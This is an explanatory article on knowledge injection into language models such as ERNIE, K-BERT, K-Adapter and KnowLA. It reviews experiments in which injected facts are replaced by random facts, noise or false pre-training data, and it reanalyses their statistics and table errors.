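# Do fine-tuned language models use the knowledge injected into them?

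## How is outside knowledge put into a language model?

Knowledge injection means giving a language model facts from an outside source to improve its performance on a task. Researchers can add the facts to the model's input, to the vectors it computes internally, or to its training data. Between 2019 and 2021, researchers published a series of methods that used knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things, and reported higher scores than the same kinds of model achieved without them. Later experiments cast doubt on whether the models improved by using the injected facts, because facts picked at random raised scores about as much as the right ones did.

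The usual method today is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds relevant passages and places them in the prompt. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes it as the default for companies whose models must answer questions about documents outside the training data. The main alternative is to train the model further, either on plain documents or on question-and-answer pairs. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) compares both kinds of training with retrieval.

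The older methods, which use knowledge graphs, are still the easiest to start with because an experimenter can take out and replace each fact separately.

### Pre-training and fine-tuning

A language model of that period is a neural network that converts text into vectors (lists of numbers). It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a starting vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, self-attention recomputes every token's vector as a weighted mix of all the tokens' vectors, with weights that depend on the vectors themselves. As a result, "bank" gets a different vector next to "river" than next to "loan".

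Most of the injection methods extend BERT, a Google model trained in two stages. For the first stage, pre-training, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018, *BERT*) took about 3.3 billion words of Wikipedia and books, picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of those, and trained the network to predict the originals from the words on both sides. This needs no human labels. For the second stage, fine-tuning, they added one output layer and trained the whole network further on a much smaller set of labelled examples for a single task, which researchers call the downstream task. Fine-tuning took at most an hour on one of Google's AI processors for any of their results. The two versions of BERT have 110 million and 340 million weights, which is tiny by present standards. Several injection methods instead use RoBERTa, which is BERT with a better pre-training procedure.

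Pre-training stores many facts in a model's weights. For example, a pre-trained model can complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Knowledge that a model can produce this way, without finding it in the input, is called parametric knowledge. This knowledge has gaps. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2019) argued in *K-BERT* that a model will learn that paracetamol treats colds only if the two words occur together many times in its training text, whereas a database needs to contain the fact only once.

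### Triples, links and entity vectors

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Beijing, capital, China). The subjects and objects are entities, such as people, places, songs and drugs. Wikidata is a general knowledge graph, and the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) is a medical one with more than four million entities and over 900 kinds of relation.

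Before a triple can be used with a text, software has to match names in the text to entries in the graph, a step called entity linking. Facts about the entities in the text are called aligned knowledge (a term unrelated to AI alignment), while facts drawn from the same graph without regard to the text are called random knowledge. Even aligned knowledge can match the text only loosely. In an example from *Improving Biomedical Pretrained Language Models with Knowledge* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2021), the word "inflammation" links to the UMLS entry for dermatitis, which is inflammation of the skin only.

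A neural network computes with numbers, so many methods first convert the graph into entity embeddings, one vector per entity. A common recipe is TransE, which Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, proposed in 2013. It gives every entity and every relation a vector and tries to make

$$\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{r} \approx \mathbf{o}$$

hold for each true triple: the vector for Beijing plus the vector for "capital" should land close to the vector for China. Training starts from random vectors. For each true triple the procedure makes a false one, by replacing either the subject or the object with a random entity, and then adjusts the vectors to reduce

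$$\big[\gamma + d(\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{r},\,\mathbf{o}) - d(\mathbf{s}'+\mathbf{r},\,\mathbf{o}')\big]_+$$

Here $d$ is a distance, $\mathbf{s}'$ and $\mathbf{o}'$ belong to the false triple, $\gamma$ is a fixed margin, and the brackets turn negative values into zero. The quantity is zero when the true triple fits better than the false one by at least $\gamma$.

The result is a single vector per entity that condenses all the triples mentioning it. The fact that Beijing is the capital of China is encoded only in where Beijing's vector lies relative to the vectors for China and for the relation, so it can't be read from Beijing's vector alone.

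### One sentence, three methods

Take a sentence that Liu and colleagues used as their example: "Tim Cook is visiting Beijing now."

ERNIE, the work of Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *ERNIE*, adds entity vectors to word vectors inside the network. The six lower layers process the words alone, as BERT does. Meanwhile an entity linker finds the two names and attaches the TransE vector for Tim Cook to the token "Tim" and the one for Beijing to the token "Beijing". In each of the six upper layers, after self-attention, a token vector $\mathbf{w}$ and its entity vector $\mathbf{e}$ go through a fusion step:

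$$\mathbf{h} = \sigma(\tilde W_t \mathbf{w} + \tilde W_e \mathbf{e} + \tilde{\mathbf{b}})$$

$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{new}} = \sigma(W_t \mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_t), \qquad \mathbf{e}_{\text{new}} = \sigma(W_e \mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b}_e)$$

The matrices $W$ and the vectors $\mathbf{b}$ hold learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a fixed non-linear function. The step adds text and knowledge into one hidden vector $\mathbf{h}$, from which the layer computes a new token vector and a new entity vector. For "visiting", which has no entity, the term $\tilde W_e \mathbf{e}$ drops out. The formula doesn't guarantee that the entity vector affects the new token vector. Training could shrink $\tilde W_e$ towards zero, and the new token vector would then approach what it would be without any knowledge.

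ERNIE needs its own round of pre-training, in which the network predicts hidden words and hidden links between tokens and entities. Linking software makes mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues attached a random entity 5% of the time to train the network to correct such errors. ERNIE had therefore been trained on some random knowledge before anyone used random knowledge to test it.

K-BERT writes the triples into the sentence itself. For "Tim Cook is visiting Beijing now", its graph lookup returns (Tim Cook, CEO, Apple), (Beijing, capital, China) and (Beijing, is a, City), and the input becomes "Tim Cook CEO Apple is visiting Beijing capital China is a City now". The result is hard to read as English, and Liu and colleagues added two devices to keep the insertions from distorting the original sentence. One preserves word order through the position number that BERT receives with each token. K-BERT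 gives "is" the number directly after that of "Cook", as if nothing had been inserted, and gives "CEO" the same number.

The other device limits which tokens can influence each other. Before the network converts its attention scores into weights, it adds a matrix $M$ to them:

$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if tokens } i \text{ and } j \text{ are in the same branch} \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

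A score of minus infinity becomes a weight of exactly zero. The original sentence is one branch, and each triple is a side branch attached to its entity. "Apple" can therefore change the vector for "Cook" directly, but it can affect the rest of the sentence, including "visiting" and "China", only through "Cook". K-BERT adds no trainable weights to BERT and uses ordinary pre-training. It uses the knowledge graph only during fine-tuning and inference.

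K-Adapter takes the example sentence as input unchanged, with no triple added. In *K-Adapter*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2020) froze the 355 million weights of RoBERTa and attached an adapter, a side network with about 42 million new weights, at three points in the stack of layers. They then trained the adapter on 5.5 million Wikipedia sentences that other researchers had matched to Wikidata triples. Given a sentence and two entities in it, the adapter had to help pick the right relation out of 430. Because RoBERTa's weights were frozen, anything K-Adapter learned about Tim Cook and Apple from this training is stored in the adapter's weights.

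Other models from the same years recombine these ideas. *Knowledge Enhanced Contextual Word Representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2019) presents KnowBert, which has an entity linker between two of BERT's middle layers. Every token can attend to the vectors of all the linked entities. *LUKE* (Yamada, Asai and colleagues, 2020) presents a model that takes entities as extra input tokens alongside the words and is pre-trained to predict hidden tokens of both kinds. After the eighth of its twelve layers, KeBioLM, the biomedical model of Yuan and colleagues, adds a weighted mix of UMLS entity vectors to the tokens that name an entity.

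### The tasks and the size of the gains

Researchers judged these models mostly on four kinds of downstream task.

| Task | What the model outputs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Named entity recognition | The stretches of text that are names, often with their kind | "Tim Cook" is a person and "Beijing" a place |
| Entity typing | The type of one given entity in a sentence | In "Bob Dylan wrote Blowin' in the Wind", Bob Dylan is a songwriter |
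| Relation classification | The relation between two given entities in a sentence | In the same sentence, Bob Dylan is the composer of Blowin' in the Wind |
| Question answering | The stretch of a given passage that answers a question | "Which city is Tim Cook visiting?" "Beijing" |

The Dylan sentence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who used it to explain why facts ought to help. Dylan also wrote the book *Chronicles: Volume One*, and a sentence saying so has the same form as the one about the song. A model can tell the songwriter from the author only if it has the fact that one work is a song and the other a book, so a wrong fact should substantially hurt its performance here. The Tim Cook sentence is different because people visit cities, so a model can tell from the words alone that Cook is a person and Beijing a place. Knowledge can matter more on a dataset with more examples like the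 Dylan sentence, but the average score doesn't show how many there are.

The usual score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's labels that are right) and recall (the share of the right labels that the model found), on a scale from 0 to 100. On Open Entity, a dataset for entity typing, BERT scores 73.6, ERNIE 75.6, RoBERTa 76.2, K-Adapter with its factual adapter 77.5, and LUKE 78.2. KeBioLM averages 87.1 over five biomedical datasets for named entity recognition, compared with 86.3 for the model it builds on. These gains range from 0.8 to 2 points, so even a small side effect of the method could account for them.

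Wang and colleagues tested whether the extra weights alone produced K-Adapter's gain. With an adapter that had not been trained on facts, K-Adapter scored 76.2 on Open Entity, the same as RoBERTa alone, so the extra weights were not enough. But training the adapter to label relations in 5.5 million sentences both exposed it to true facts and trained it at labelling relations, and this control cannot separate the two effects.

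### Replacing the knowledge

A cleaner test keeps the method and changes only the facts. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, wrote all the methods in one general form,

$$y = f(x, k)$$

where $x$ is the text, $k$ the knowledge, $f$ the network and $y$ the answer. Comparing ERNIE with BERT changes $f$ and $k$ together. If an experimenter instead leaves $f$ as designed and replaces $k$ by random knowledge, the network has the same layers and receives the same kind of additional input, and only the match between facts and text is gone. Any drop in the score then measures what the match was worth. Noise injection goes a step further and puts random numbers in the place of $k$. Random facts are still facts, with vectors or words typical of the graph, so a comparison of random facts with noise tests whether it matters that the input is knowledge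 at all.

What such a test can establish depends on when the facts are replaced. Fu and colleagues replaced them in both training and testing, so they compared separately trained networks. A network that sees only random facts during fine-tuning can learn to ignore them, so it might score the same as a network that was fine-tuned on matching facts and relies on them heavily. Finding out whether the second network relies on its facts requires keeping its weights fixed and changing $k$ after training.

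K-Adapter has no $k$ to change at that point. Song, Yan and colleagues (2025) write the adapter case as $y = M(x; \theta, \phi)$ in *Injecting Domain-Specific Knowledge into Large Language Models*, where $\theta$ is the original weights and $\phi$ is the added ones. The knowledge is in $\phi$, so an experimenter who wants to swap the facts has to change the adapter's training data and train again.

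### Three senses of "using" knowledge

It follows that "the model uses the knowledge" can mean several things, and different experiments test different ones. It helps to give them names.

Recall here means producing a fact that is not in the input, which is unrelated to the recall used in F1. Peters and colleagues measured it by having models fill in a missing entity in statements of Wikidata facts. They scored the models by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first in the model's ranking and 0.5 if it always comes second. BERT scored 0.09 and the best version of KnowBert 0.31. *What Has Been Enhanced in my Knowledge-Enhanced Language Model?* (Hou, Fu and Sachan, 2022) instead used a probe of the models' internal vectors, and estimated that ERNIE and K-Adapter had each absorbed less than 30% of the triples in their training material. That percentage depends on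 a rule-of-thumb cut-off, so it suggests only that much of the material left little trace.

Sensitivity means the model's answers change when the knowledge changes. With K-BERT, one could replace "CEO Apple" with another triple and see whether the output for the sentence changes.

Dependence means that the model's accuracy depends on the knowledge being right, so wrong or mismatched facts make it worse at the task. In a model with fixed weights, dependence implies sensitivity, because accuracy cannot fall unless some answers change. But sensitivity does not imply dependence, because new facts might correct fifty answers and spoil fifty others, leaving accuracy unchanged.

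Recall guarantees neither of the others, and a model can also depend on a triple in its input that it could never have recalled. Kazemnejad, Rezagholizadeh and colleagues (2023) best demonstrate that recall is not enough, in *Measuring the Knowledge Acquisition-Utilization Gap in Pretrained Language Models*. For each model, they collected facts it could already complete correctly, such as that Barack Obama graduated from Harvard, and built a downstream task from those facts alone. The model had to pick the sentence with the right answer from a set of near misses such as "Barack Obama earned a degree from Stanford". They fine-tuned it on 60% of its own facts and tested it on the other 40%. Since right and wrong sentences came from the same templates, the model could not use wording to find the answer, and one that applied what it could recall should have made almost no errors. All the models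 fell well short of that. Larger models, up to 13 billion weights, could recall more facts, but the gap between what they recalled and what they applied did not close.

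## What happens when the injected knowledge is replaced by random facts or noise?

In 2023, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned each of five knowledge-injected models (ERNIE, K-BERT, LUKE, KnowBert and KeBioLM) both with facts that matched the text and with facts drawn at random. The scores hardly differed. They also tried noise with three of the models and got much the same result. All five models belong to BERT's generation, so the findings may not apply to today's far larger models.

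### The experiment

The experiment had aligned, random and noise conditions. Each model received the same kind of knowledge in testing as in fine-tuning, so it could adapt to it. In the random condition, the token "Beijing" might be paired with the vector for a Brazilian footballer. The noise consisted of random numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve).

Fu and colleagues did not change pre-training. This matters most for ERNIE, which had already processed about 140 million matched entities in Wikipedia before it received random ones. Whatever it learned from the matched entities was still in its weights in all three conditions.

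They ran each condition with five random seeds. A seed determines the random parts of training, such as the order of the examples, so runs that differ only in seed usually get slightly different scores. The table gives average F1 for the three models run in all three conditions.

| Model and task | Aligned | Random | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE, entity typing (Open Entity) | 75.33 | 75.37 | 75.07 |
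| K-BERT, medical named entity recognition | 94.00 | 93.89 | 93.79 |
| LUKE, question answering (SQuAD) | 92.34 | 92.39 | 92.33 |

The largest gap in any row is 0.30 points, and random facts perform slightly better than the correct ones in two of the three rows.

The three tasks are not equally good tests. SQuAD consists of questions about Wikipedia passages, and a model that reads the passage well doesn't much need LUKE's extra entities, so it is not very surprising that the wrong ones do no harm. The medical task is to find the names of things like diseases and treatments in electronic patient records, where the surrounding words often reveal the answer. Open Entity is the best test of the three because it involves entity typing, one of the tasks that Zhang and colleagues illustrated with the Dylan sentence. Replacing the song's vector with a random one in that sentence should hurt performance.

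Fu and colleagues tested KnowBert and KeBioLM with aligned and random knowledge only, and saw no notable advantage for aligned knowledge in either model. KnowBert draws on Wikipedia and on WordNet, a database of word meanings, and its tests included WiC, which involves deciding whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. KeBioLM was tested on finding the names of chemicals, diseases, genes and other biological entities in text from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. Its null result is hard to interpret because its published gain was only 0.8 points, and a test has to be very precise to detect so small an effect.

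Fu and colleagues concluded that injection methods are "not generally grounded in the knowledge injected in the fine-tuning stage", and that models treat the knowledge much like white noise. They found one clear exception, the relation dataset FewRel, on which ERNIE scored about two points higher with aligned facts.

### How much do equal scores show?

Two average scores can be equal because matching the facts to the text doesn't improve the scores, or because the scores vary too much between runs to detect a real difference with only five runs. A confidence interval helps distinguish these cases by giving the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well.

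Fu and colleagues print a spread after each average, as in 63.79 ± 3.60. The calculation below takes these spreads to be standard deviations across the five runs. Let $\bar a$ and $\bar r$ be the average scores with aligned and random facts, and $s_a$ and $s_r$ their standard deviations. A 95% interval for the true difference is then

$$(\bar a - \bar r) \;\pm\; 2.31\sqrt{\frac{s_a^2 + s_r^2}{5}}$$

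where 2.31 is the standard multiplier for comparing two groups of five runs.

For ERNIE on Open Entity this gives −0.04 ± 0.5, so matching facts could raise or lower the score by up to about half a point. ERNIE's published gain over BERT on this dataset was 2 points, so the match between facts and text at the fine-tuning stage can account for at most a quarter of that gain. This treats the reported spreads as standard deviations. If they were standard errors, which are smaller by a factor of √5, the interval would widen to about ± 1.1, and the match could still explain only a little more than half of the gain at most.

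TACRED is another matter. It is a relation dataset with 42 possible labels, one of them "no relation". ERNIE scored 63.79 ± 3.60 on it with aligned facts and 63.73 ± 3.64 with random ones. The two averages are only 0.06 apart, which looks like even better evidence of no difference than a gap of, say, half a point would be. But the interval is

$$0.06 \;\pm\; 2.31\sqrt{\frac{3.60^2 + 3.64^2}{5}} \;=\; 0.06 \pm 5.3$$

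ERNIE's published gain over BERT on TACRED was also about 2 points. The TACRED comparison doesn't show whether matching facts help, because with an interval of −5.2 to 5.4, they could account for all of that gain, add more than twice as much, or lower the score. With runs this variable, narrowing the interval to ±1 would take about 100 runs per condition.

A standard deviation of 3.6 is strange because it is roughly ten times ERNIE's on the much smaller Open Entity dataset. One failed run could be responsible. For example, four runs at 65.4 and one at 57.4 would give 63.80 ± 3.58, very close to the average and spread that Fu and colleagues report for aligned facts. The individual scores would show whether this happened.

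The noise condition on Open Entity falls in between. Aligned facts beat noise by 0.26 points, and the interval is again about ± 0.5 if the noise runs varied about as much as the others. The right vectors might therefore score as much as three quarters of a point higher than random numbers, which would be a real effect but still well short of the published gain.

These intervals cover only random variation between training runs. Every run on Open Entity used the same 2,000 test sentences, and a different 2,000 might contain more cases like the Dylan one, where the answer depends on the fact.

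### Did random facts raise the score at all?

Fu and colleagues' Open Entity result is good evidence that random facts do as well as matching ones. Their evidence that random facts do better than no facts is weaker, because that claim needs a comparison with a model that received no facts. They did not run this baseline for ERNIE themselves, and instead copied BERT's scores from Zhang and colleagues' 2019 paper.

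The copied baseline probably does little harm on Open Entity. Fu and colleagues' aligned ERNIE scored 75.33, close to the published 75.56, so they seem to have reproduced the original set-up fairly well. ERNIE with random facts scored 75.37, 1.8 points above the copied BERT score of 73.56. Scores in Fu and colleagues' own experiments varied by around a third of a point between runs, so chance variation in the BERT run is unlikely to explain the whole gap. A difference in tuning is harder to rule out. Zhang and colleagues tried several learning rates and between 3 and 10 passes over the training data, and such choices can produce a gap between two laboratories' results.

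On TACRED, the copied baseline makes the comparison unusable. BERT's score there is 66.00 and ERNIE's published score is 67.97, but ERNIE scored under 64 when Fu and colleagues ran it, whichever facts it had. Something evidently went wrong in the reproduction, perhaps the failed run suggested above, though even without that run the average would be 65.4, still below BERT. An experiment in which injection lowers the score can't show that random facts account for the improvement.

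Even where ERNIE beats BERT, its extra layers and pre-training may be the reason. Fine-tuning ERNIE without entities is a closer control, but Zhang and colleagues ran it only on FewRel, the dataset that was the exception. Without entities, ERNIE's score there fell from 88.32 to 85.79, still 0.9 points above BERT. They attributed this remaining advantage to knowledge ERNIE had learned in pre-training.

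The same could be true on Open Entity. If most of ERNIE's 2 points came from its pre-training, then it would score about 75 with aligned facts, random facts or noise because none of them had an effect, and it would be wrong to say that random facts "help". Fu and colleagues' results fit this explanation as well as they fit the explanation that random input is beneficial. Either way, ERNIE gained little or nothing on this dataset from having the right vectors during fine-tuning.

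### Errors in the tables

The separate tables of noise results for ERNIE and LUKE contain a labelling error. Each has a row labelled "Random" for comparison, but the numbers in that row are the ones that earlier tables give for aligned facts. For example, the 75.33 listed as ERNIE's score with random facts is its score with the right ones. The noise tables therefore compare noise with aligned knowledge. This changes no conclusion, because the aligned and random scores differ by only 0.04 for ERNIE and 0.05 for LUKE.

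A second error is also in ERNIE's results on TACRED, where the printed F1 for random facts is 63.73 but the precision and recall beside it give only 62.8. Averaging over seeds can't explain this, because the average of several F1 scores is never higher than the F1 computed from the average precision and recall. At least one of the three printed numbers must therefore be wrong. If the true F1 was 62.8 or lower, aligned facts led random facts by at least 1 point, which is still far inside the interval of ± 5.3.

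The paper also contains smaller slips. Its count of 12 datasets is correct only if it includes either FewRel, whose results are in an appendix, or COPA, a test of causal reasoning for which the paper lists a licence but no scores. The appendix also lists HowNet, one of K-BERT's Chinese knowledge graphs, as having "52576 million triples", which would make it thousands of times larger than the other graphs in the study. The correct figure is presumably 52,576.

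Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a selection of methods, looked mainly at fine-tuning and lacked the computing power for larger models. Their limitations section is the same in the preprint and the published version, and it doesn't mention the copied baselines or the failure to reproduce ERNIE on TACRED. The two versions differ in small ways, such as the wording of the abstract, but have identical scores for FewRel.

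None of this affects the Open Entity result, which is the best evidence in the study. But it is a reason for someone else to repeat the experiment, running the baselines in the same code and publishing every individual score.

### Random vectors in Llama 2

As of December 2026, there seems to be no direct replication of the 2023 experiments and no published reply to them, but several researchers have run similar controls on newer models, usually while testing something else.

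The closest test is by Luo, Sun and colleagues (2024), who injected entity vectors into Llama 2 in *KnowLA*. Llama 2 is a Meta model with 7 billion weights, about 60 times as many as the smaller BERT. KnowLA is an extra layer placed after the last of Llama 2's 32 layers. Software picks out the important words of the input and links each to at most five entities in a knowledge graph. The new layer then mixes those entities' TransE vectors into the word vectors. Luo and colleagues froze Llama 2's own weights and trained the layer together with LoRA, a set of small add-on matrices that reduces the computation needed for fine-tuning. They trained on 52,000 general instructions with answers, not on the benchmarks used for testing, whereas Fu and colleagues trained their models on each task before testing them.

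As a control, Luo and colleagues replaced the TransE vectors by randomly initialised ones. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | No injection | Random vectors | WordNet | ConceptNet | Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 56.92 | 57.49 | 58.07 | 58.39 | 57.90 |
| SIQA | 52.61 | 52.61 | 53.22 | 53.22 | 53.21 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 28.93 | 29.26 | 30.00 | 30.19 | 29.39 |
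| WebQuestionsSP | 67.55 | 67.68 | 67.43 | 68.12 | 67.49 |
| TriviaQA | 68.70 | 69.34 | 69.27 | 69.40 | 68.92 |

On the first three benchmarks, which are multiple-choice tests of common sense and reasoning, the random vectors score lower than all three knowledge graphs. The other two are closed-book tests, where the model has to answer factual questions without looking anything up. On these, the random vectors beat WordNet and Wikidata and trail only ConceptNet, a graph of everyday concepts. The TriviaQA result is especially hard to reconcile with the idea that the injected facts cause the improvement. Wikidata is the most relevant of the three graphs to trivia questions, but it raised the score by 0.22 points, while random vectors raised it by 0.64.

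CommonsenseQA's development set has 1,221 questions, and the accuracies Luo and colleagues report correspond to 713 right answers with ConceptNet, 702 with random vectors and 695 with no injection. They took the multiple-choice results as a sign that entity knowledge is more useful than random vectors. They may be right, but ConceptNet's lead over random vectors on this benchmark is only 11 questions, and without repeated runs we can't tell how much of it is due to chance.

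Part of the gain may also come from the weights that KnowLA adds. When Luo and colleagues doubled the size of the LoRA matrices and injected nothing, the model had almost as many trainable weights as KnowLA. It scored 57.90 on CommonsenseQA, the same as KnowLA with Wikidata, and 53.17 on SIQA, where KnowLA reaches 53.2 with the graphs. On the closed-book tests the larger LoRA was slightly worse than the smaller one, so extra weights can't explain the gain there.

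An example from Luo and colleagues suggests that a correct answer need not come from the knowledge graph. Asked what the snark turns into in Lewis Carroll's *The Hunting of the Snark*, Llama 2 without injection listed several animals, including a dragon and a crocodile. With ConceptNet injected, it correctly answered a Boojum. ConceptNet has no entry for the Boojum, so the answer must already have been in Llama 2. Luo and colleagues argue that the injected vectors activated it, but they don't show what the model answered with random vectors, which would have been the natural check. They remark that random perturbations seem to improve Llama 2 on some tasks, and leave the matter to future research.

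This control is also less disruptive than Fu and colleagues' random condition. If every entity kept the same random vector throughout, as the description suggests, the vector contained no facts about the entity but still identified it. The model could in principle learn to recognise an entity by its vector, just as it recognises a word.

### A constant in place of a graph

Di Francesco, Jain and colleagues reported a more severe control in *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting* (October 2026). They examined G-Retriever, a system that gives a language model the same piece of a knowledge graph in two forms. One is a plain list of the nodes and links in the prompt. The other is a graph token, a single vector that a separate neural network computes from the graph and inserts before the text as if it were a word. Training adjusts only this network, while the language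 model, again Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, stays frozen.

As a control, Di Francesco and colleagues trained a version that replaced the graph token with a single learned vector, the same for every question. This version could get information about the graph only from the text, so it should have done worse if the graph token contributed facts.

| Benchmark | Graph token | Constant token |
|---|---|---|
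| ExplaGraphs | 85.56 | 85.56 |
| SceneGraphs | 81.35 | 81.40 |
| WebQSP | 70.33 | 71.25 |

The constant did as well on all three. Di Francesco and colleagues were also more careful about measurement noise than the earlier studies. They found that evaluating the same trained model a second time could shift its WebQSP score by about 1 point, so they did not count differences under 2 points as real. By that standard, neither the constant's lead on WebQSP nor any other difference in the table counts as real.

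The constant could match the graph tokens because training had produced nearly identical tokens for different questions. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, was between 0.985 and 0.998 in every configuration. The model still depended on having a nonzero token in that position, since setting it to zero lowered the score by 60 to 82 points.

This result is cleaner than ERNIE's in one way, because the control went through the same training as the system it was compared with, and no baseline came from another laboratory. But it doesn't show that Llama 2 ignored the graph. When Di Francesco and colleagues removed the written list of nodes and links from the prompt, accuracy fell by between 19 and 51 points. Some of that drop may have occurred because the system had always had the list in training. Still, the facts written as text clearly affected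 accuracy in a way that the facts condensed into a vector did not. Fu and colleagues' results for K-BERT, which also receives its facts as words, show no such difference, but the patient records it worked on may have contained enough clues without them.

### A task that depends on the graph

In all the tasks so far, a model could succeed without the injected facts by using clues in the text or what it already knows. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Evidence Is Not Enough*, used a task that makes this much harder. Their model has to state how many links, from one to five, separate two nodes of a graph, and guessing gives 20% correct. For this task, they built a system on the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 that receives part of the graph as a sequence of vectors. They compared its answers when the vectors were in order and when they were shuffled.

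On a graph of books from the website GoodReads, shuffling cut accuracy from 76.6% to 34.2%, so the system clearly depended on how its input was organised. On PubMed, a graph of medical papers and their citations, shuffling cut accuracy only from 52.0% to 51.3%. The effect of shuffling can therefore differ greatly between datasets for the same method, even on a task designed to require the graph, and a null result on one dataset is weak evidence about another. The PubMed result is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the system's input notes which nodes are the two endpoints and how many links a node has, and shuffling may leave enough of these clues intact for the model to do as well as before.

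## Does it matter whether the facts taught before fine-tuning are true?

Whether the facts are true seems to matter very little on most standard tests. In *Does the Correctness of Factual Knowledge Matter* (2023), Cao, Tang and colleagues pre-trained models on material in which they had made most of the facts false. One of the models became much worse at recalling true facts, but after fine-tuning it did about as well on downstream tasks as the same model pre-trained on the original material. Fu and colleagues could not test this because they left pre-training unchanged.

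### Two ways to make a fact false

Cao and colleagues swapped the names of people, places and organisations. In a same-type swap, "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" becomes "Bill Gates is the CEO of Apple", which is false but could have been true. In a different-type swap, the sentence becomes "Microsoft is the CEO of Apple", which makes no sense because a company can't be a CEO. They took each entity's type from Wikidata.

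A model trained on same-type swaps can still learn that CEOs are people. Different-type swaps corrupt that information too, so they should harm a task like entity typing more, if the task depends on what the model learned in pre-training.

Cao and colleagues tried both swaps on three models:

- They trained the smaller BERT from scratch on Wikipedia, after altering 13.5 million of its 14.5 million paragraphs (93%).
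- For ERNIE, they replaced the entity vectors in 91% of the 6.1 million examples used in its own round of pre-training.
- For K-Adapter, they replaced the entities in 84% of the 5.6 million examples that train the adapter.

BERT is the strictest test of the three because it had no other source of true facts. ERNIE starts from the weights of Google's original BERT, and K-Adapter is added to a pretrained RoBERTa, so both had already learned from ordinary text. But even for BERT, the share of false statements may have been lower than 93%, because that is the share of paragraphs altered, and a paragraph presumably counts as altered if a single name in it changed.

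### Did the models learn the false facts?

Cao and colleagues measured recall with LAMA, a test from *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019). LAMA draws on collections of known facts and turns each fact into a sentence with a gap, such as "Tim Cook is the CEO of ___". The model ranks every word in a fixed vocabulary as a possible filler, and its score depends on how highly it ranks the right one. The test involves no fine-tuning, so the model has to rely on what it learned in pre-training.

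| Model | True facts | Same-type swaps | Different-type swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 28.18 | 11.62 | 10.34 |
| ERNIE | 29.21 | 25.31 | 25.67 |

BERT lost about 60% of its score. ERNIE lost only about 4 points, probably because it kept much of what Google's BERT had learned from the real Wikipedia.

Cao and colleagues concluded that the injection had worked. BERT's scores do show that the pre-training text determined which true facts it could recall. But LAMA tests only true facts, so a low score doesn't show that BERT learned the false ones. A BERT trained on text with all the names deleted would presumably score low too.

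The evidence that BERT learned false facts consists of two examples. In one, Cao and colleagues replaced Cicero with the singer Lorde and Rome with Disney, and BERT completed "Lorde was born in" with "Disney". In the other, they replaced Mahatma Gandhi with Luzon, an island in the Philippines, and India with Nevada, and BERT completed "Luzon was born in" with "Nevada". A LAMA-style test of several thousand of the false statements would have shown how typical these answers were.

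The examples also suggest that each name always had the same replacement. If so, the altered Wikipedia was false but fairly consistent, and BERT could still learn from it how facts tend to fit together, for example that someone born in a city is usually a citizen of that city's country. The experiment would then test whether facts need to be true, but not whether they need to be consistent with each other.

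BERT's remaining 10 to 12 points may come from facts that the swaps did not change. LAMA draws partly on ConceptNet, and a statement like "Ravens can fly" contains no name to replace. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) notes that LAMA gives only a lower bound on a model's knowledge, because a model may fail on one wording of a fact and succeed on another. This matters less when comparing versions of BERT that all get the same wording.

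Cao and colleagues report no LAMA score for K-Adapter. Wang and colleagues had found that the adapter, trained on true facts, raised RoBERTa's score from 4.8 to 7.0 on one part of LAMA and from 27.1 to 29.1 on another. Since true facts added only about 2 points, the swaps had little injected knowledge to corrupt in K-Adapter.

### Scores after fine-tuning

Cao and colleagues then fine-tuned each version of BERT on several tasks, with five random seeds per task. CoNLL-2003 and OntoNotes test named entity recognition. The two ACE datasets test relation extraction, for which the models received the correct entities. Natural Questions consists of questions people typed into Google, FEVER tests whether a model can tell if a claim is true, and GLUE is a collection of language tasks such as judging sentiment or recognising paraphrases.

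| Dataset | True facts | Same-type swaps | p | Different-type swaps | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | 91.37 | 91.22 | 0.385 | 91.18 | 0.290 |
| OntoNotes | 88.92 | 88.87 | 0.542 | 88.72 | 0.061 |
| ACE 2004 | 72.18 | 71.79 | 0.265 | 72.56 | 0.250 |
| ACE 2005 | 72.93 | 73.12 | 0.755 | 73.86 | 0.154 |
| Natural Questions | 50.36 | 50.38 | 0.849 | 50.34 | 0.902 |
| FEVER | 88.58 | 88.40 | 0.273 | 88.23 | 0.089 |
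| GLUE | 80.26 | 80.07 | 0.560 | 80.18 | 0.758 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the swaps had no effect on the average score. Researchers usually call a difference significant when p is below 0.05. None of the differences for BERT, ERNIE or K-Adapter is significant by that standard, except again on FewRel, where ERNIE did worse with false facts.

A p-value above 0.05 doesn't prove that two scores are equal. For example, ERNIE's score on FIGER, an entity typing dataset, fell from 71.43 to 70.00 with different-type swaps (p = 0.197). The 95% interval for the true difference is 1.4 ± 2.3 points, and ERNIE's published gain over BERT on FIGER was 1.8 points, so true facts might account for all of that gain or none of it.

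The BERT results are more precise. For Natural Questions, the interval for the advantage of true facts over same-type swaps is

$$(50.36 - 50.38) \;\pm\; 2.31\sqrt{\frac{0.21^2 + 0.14^2}{4}} \;=\; -0.02 \pm 0.29$$

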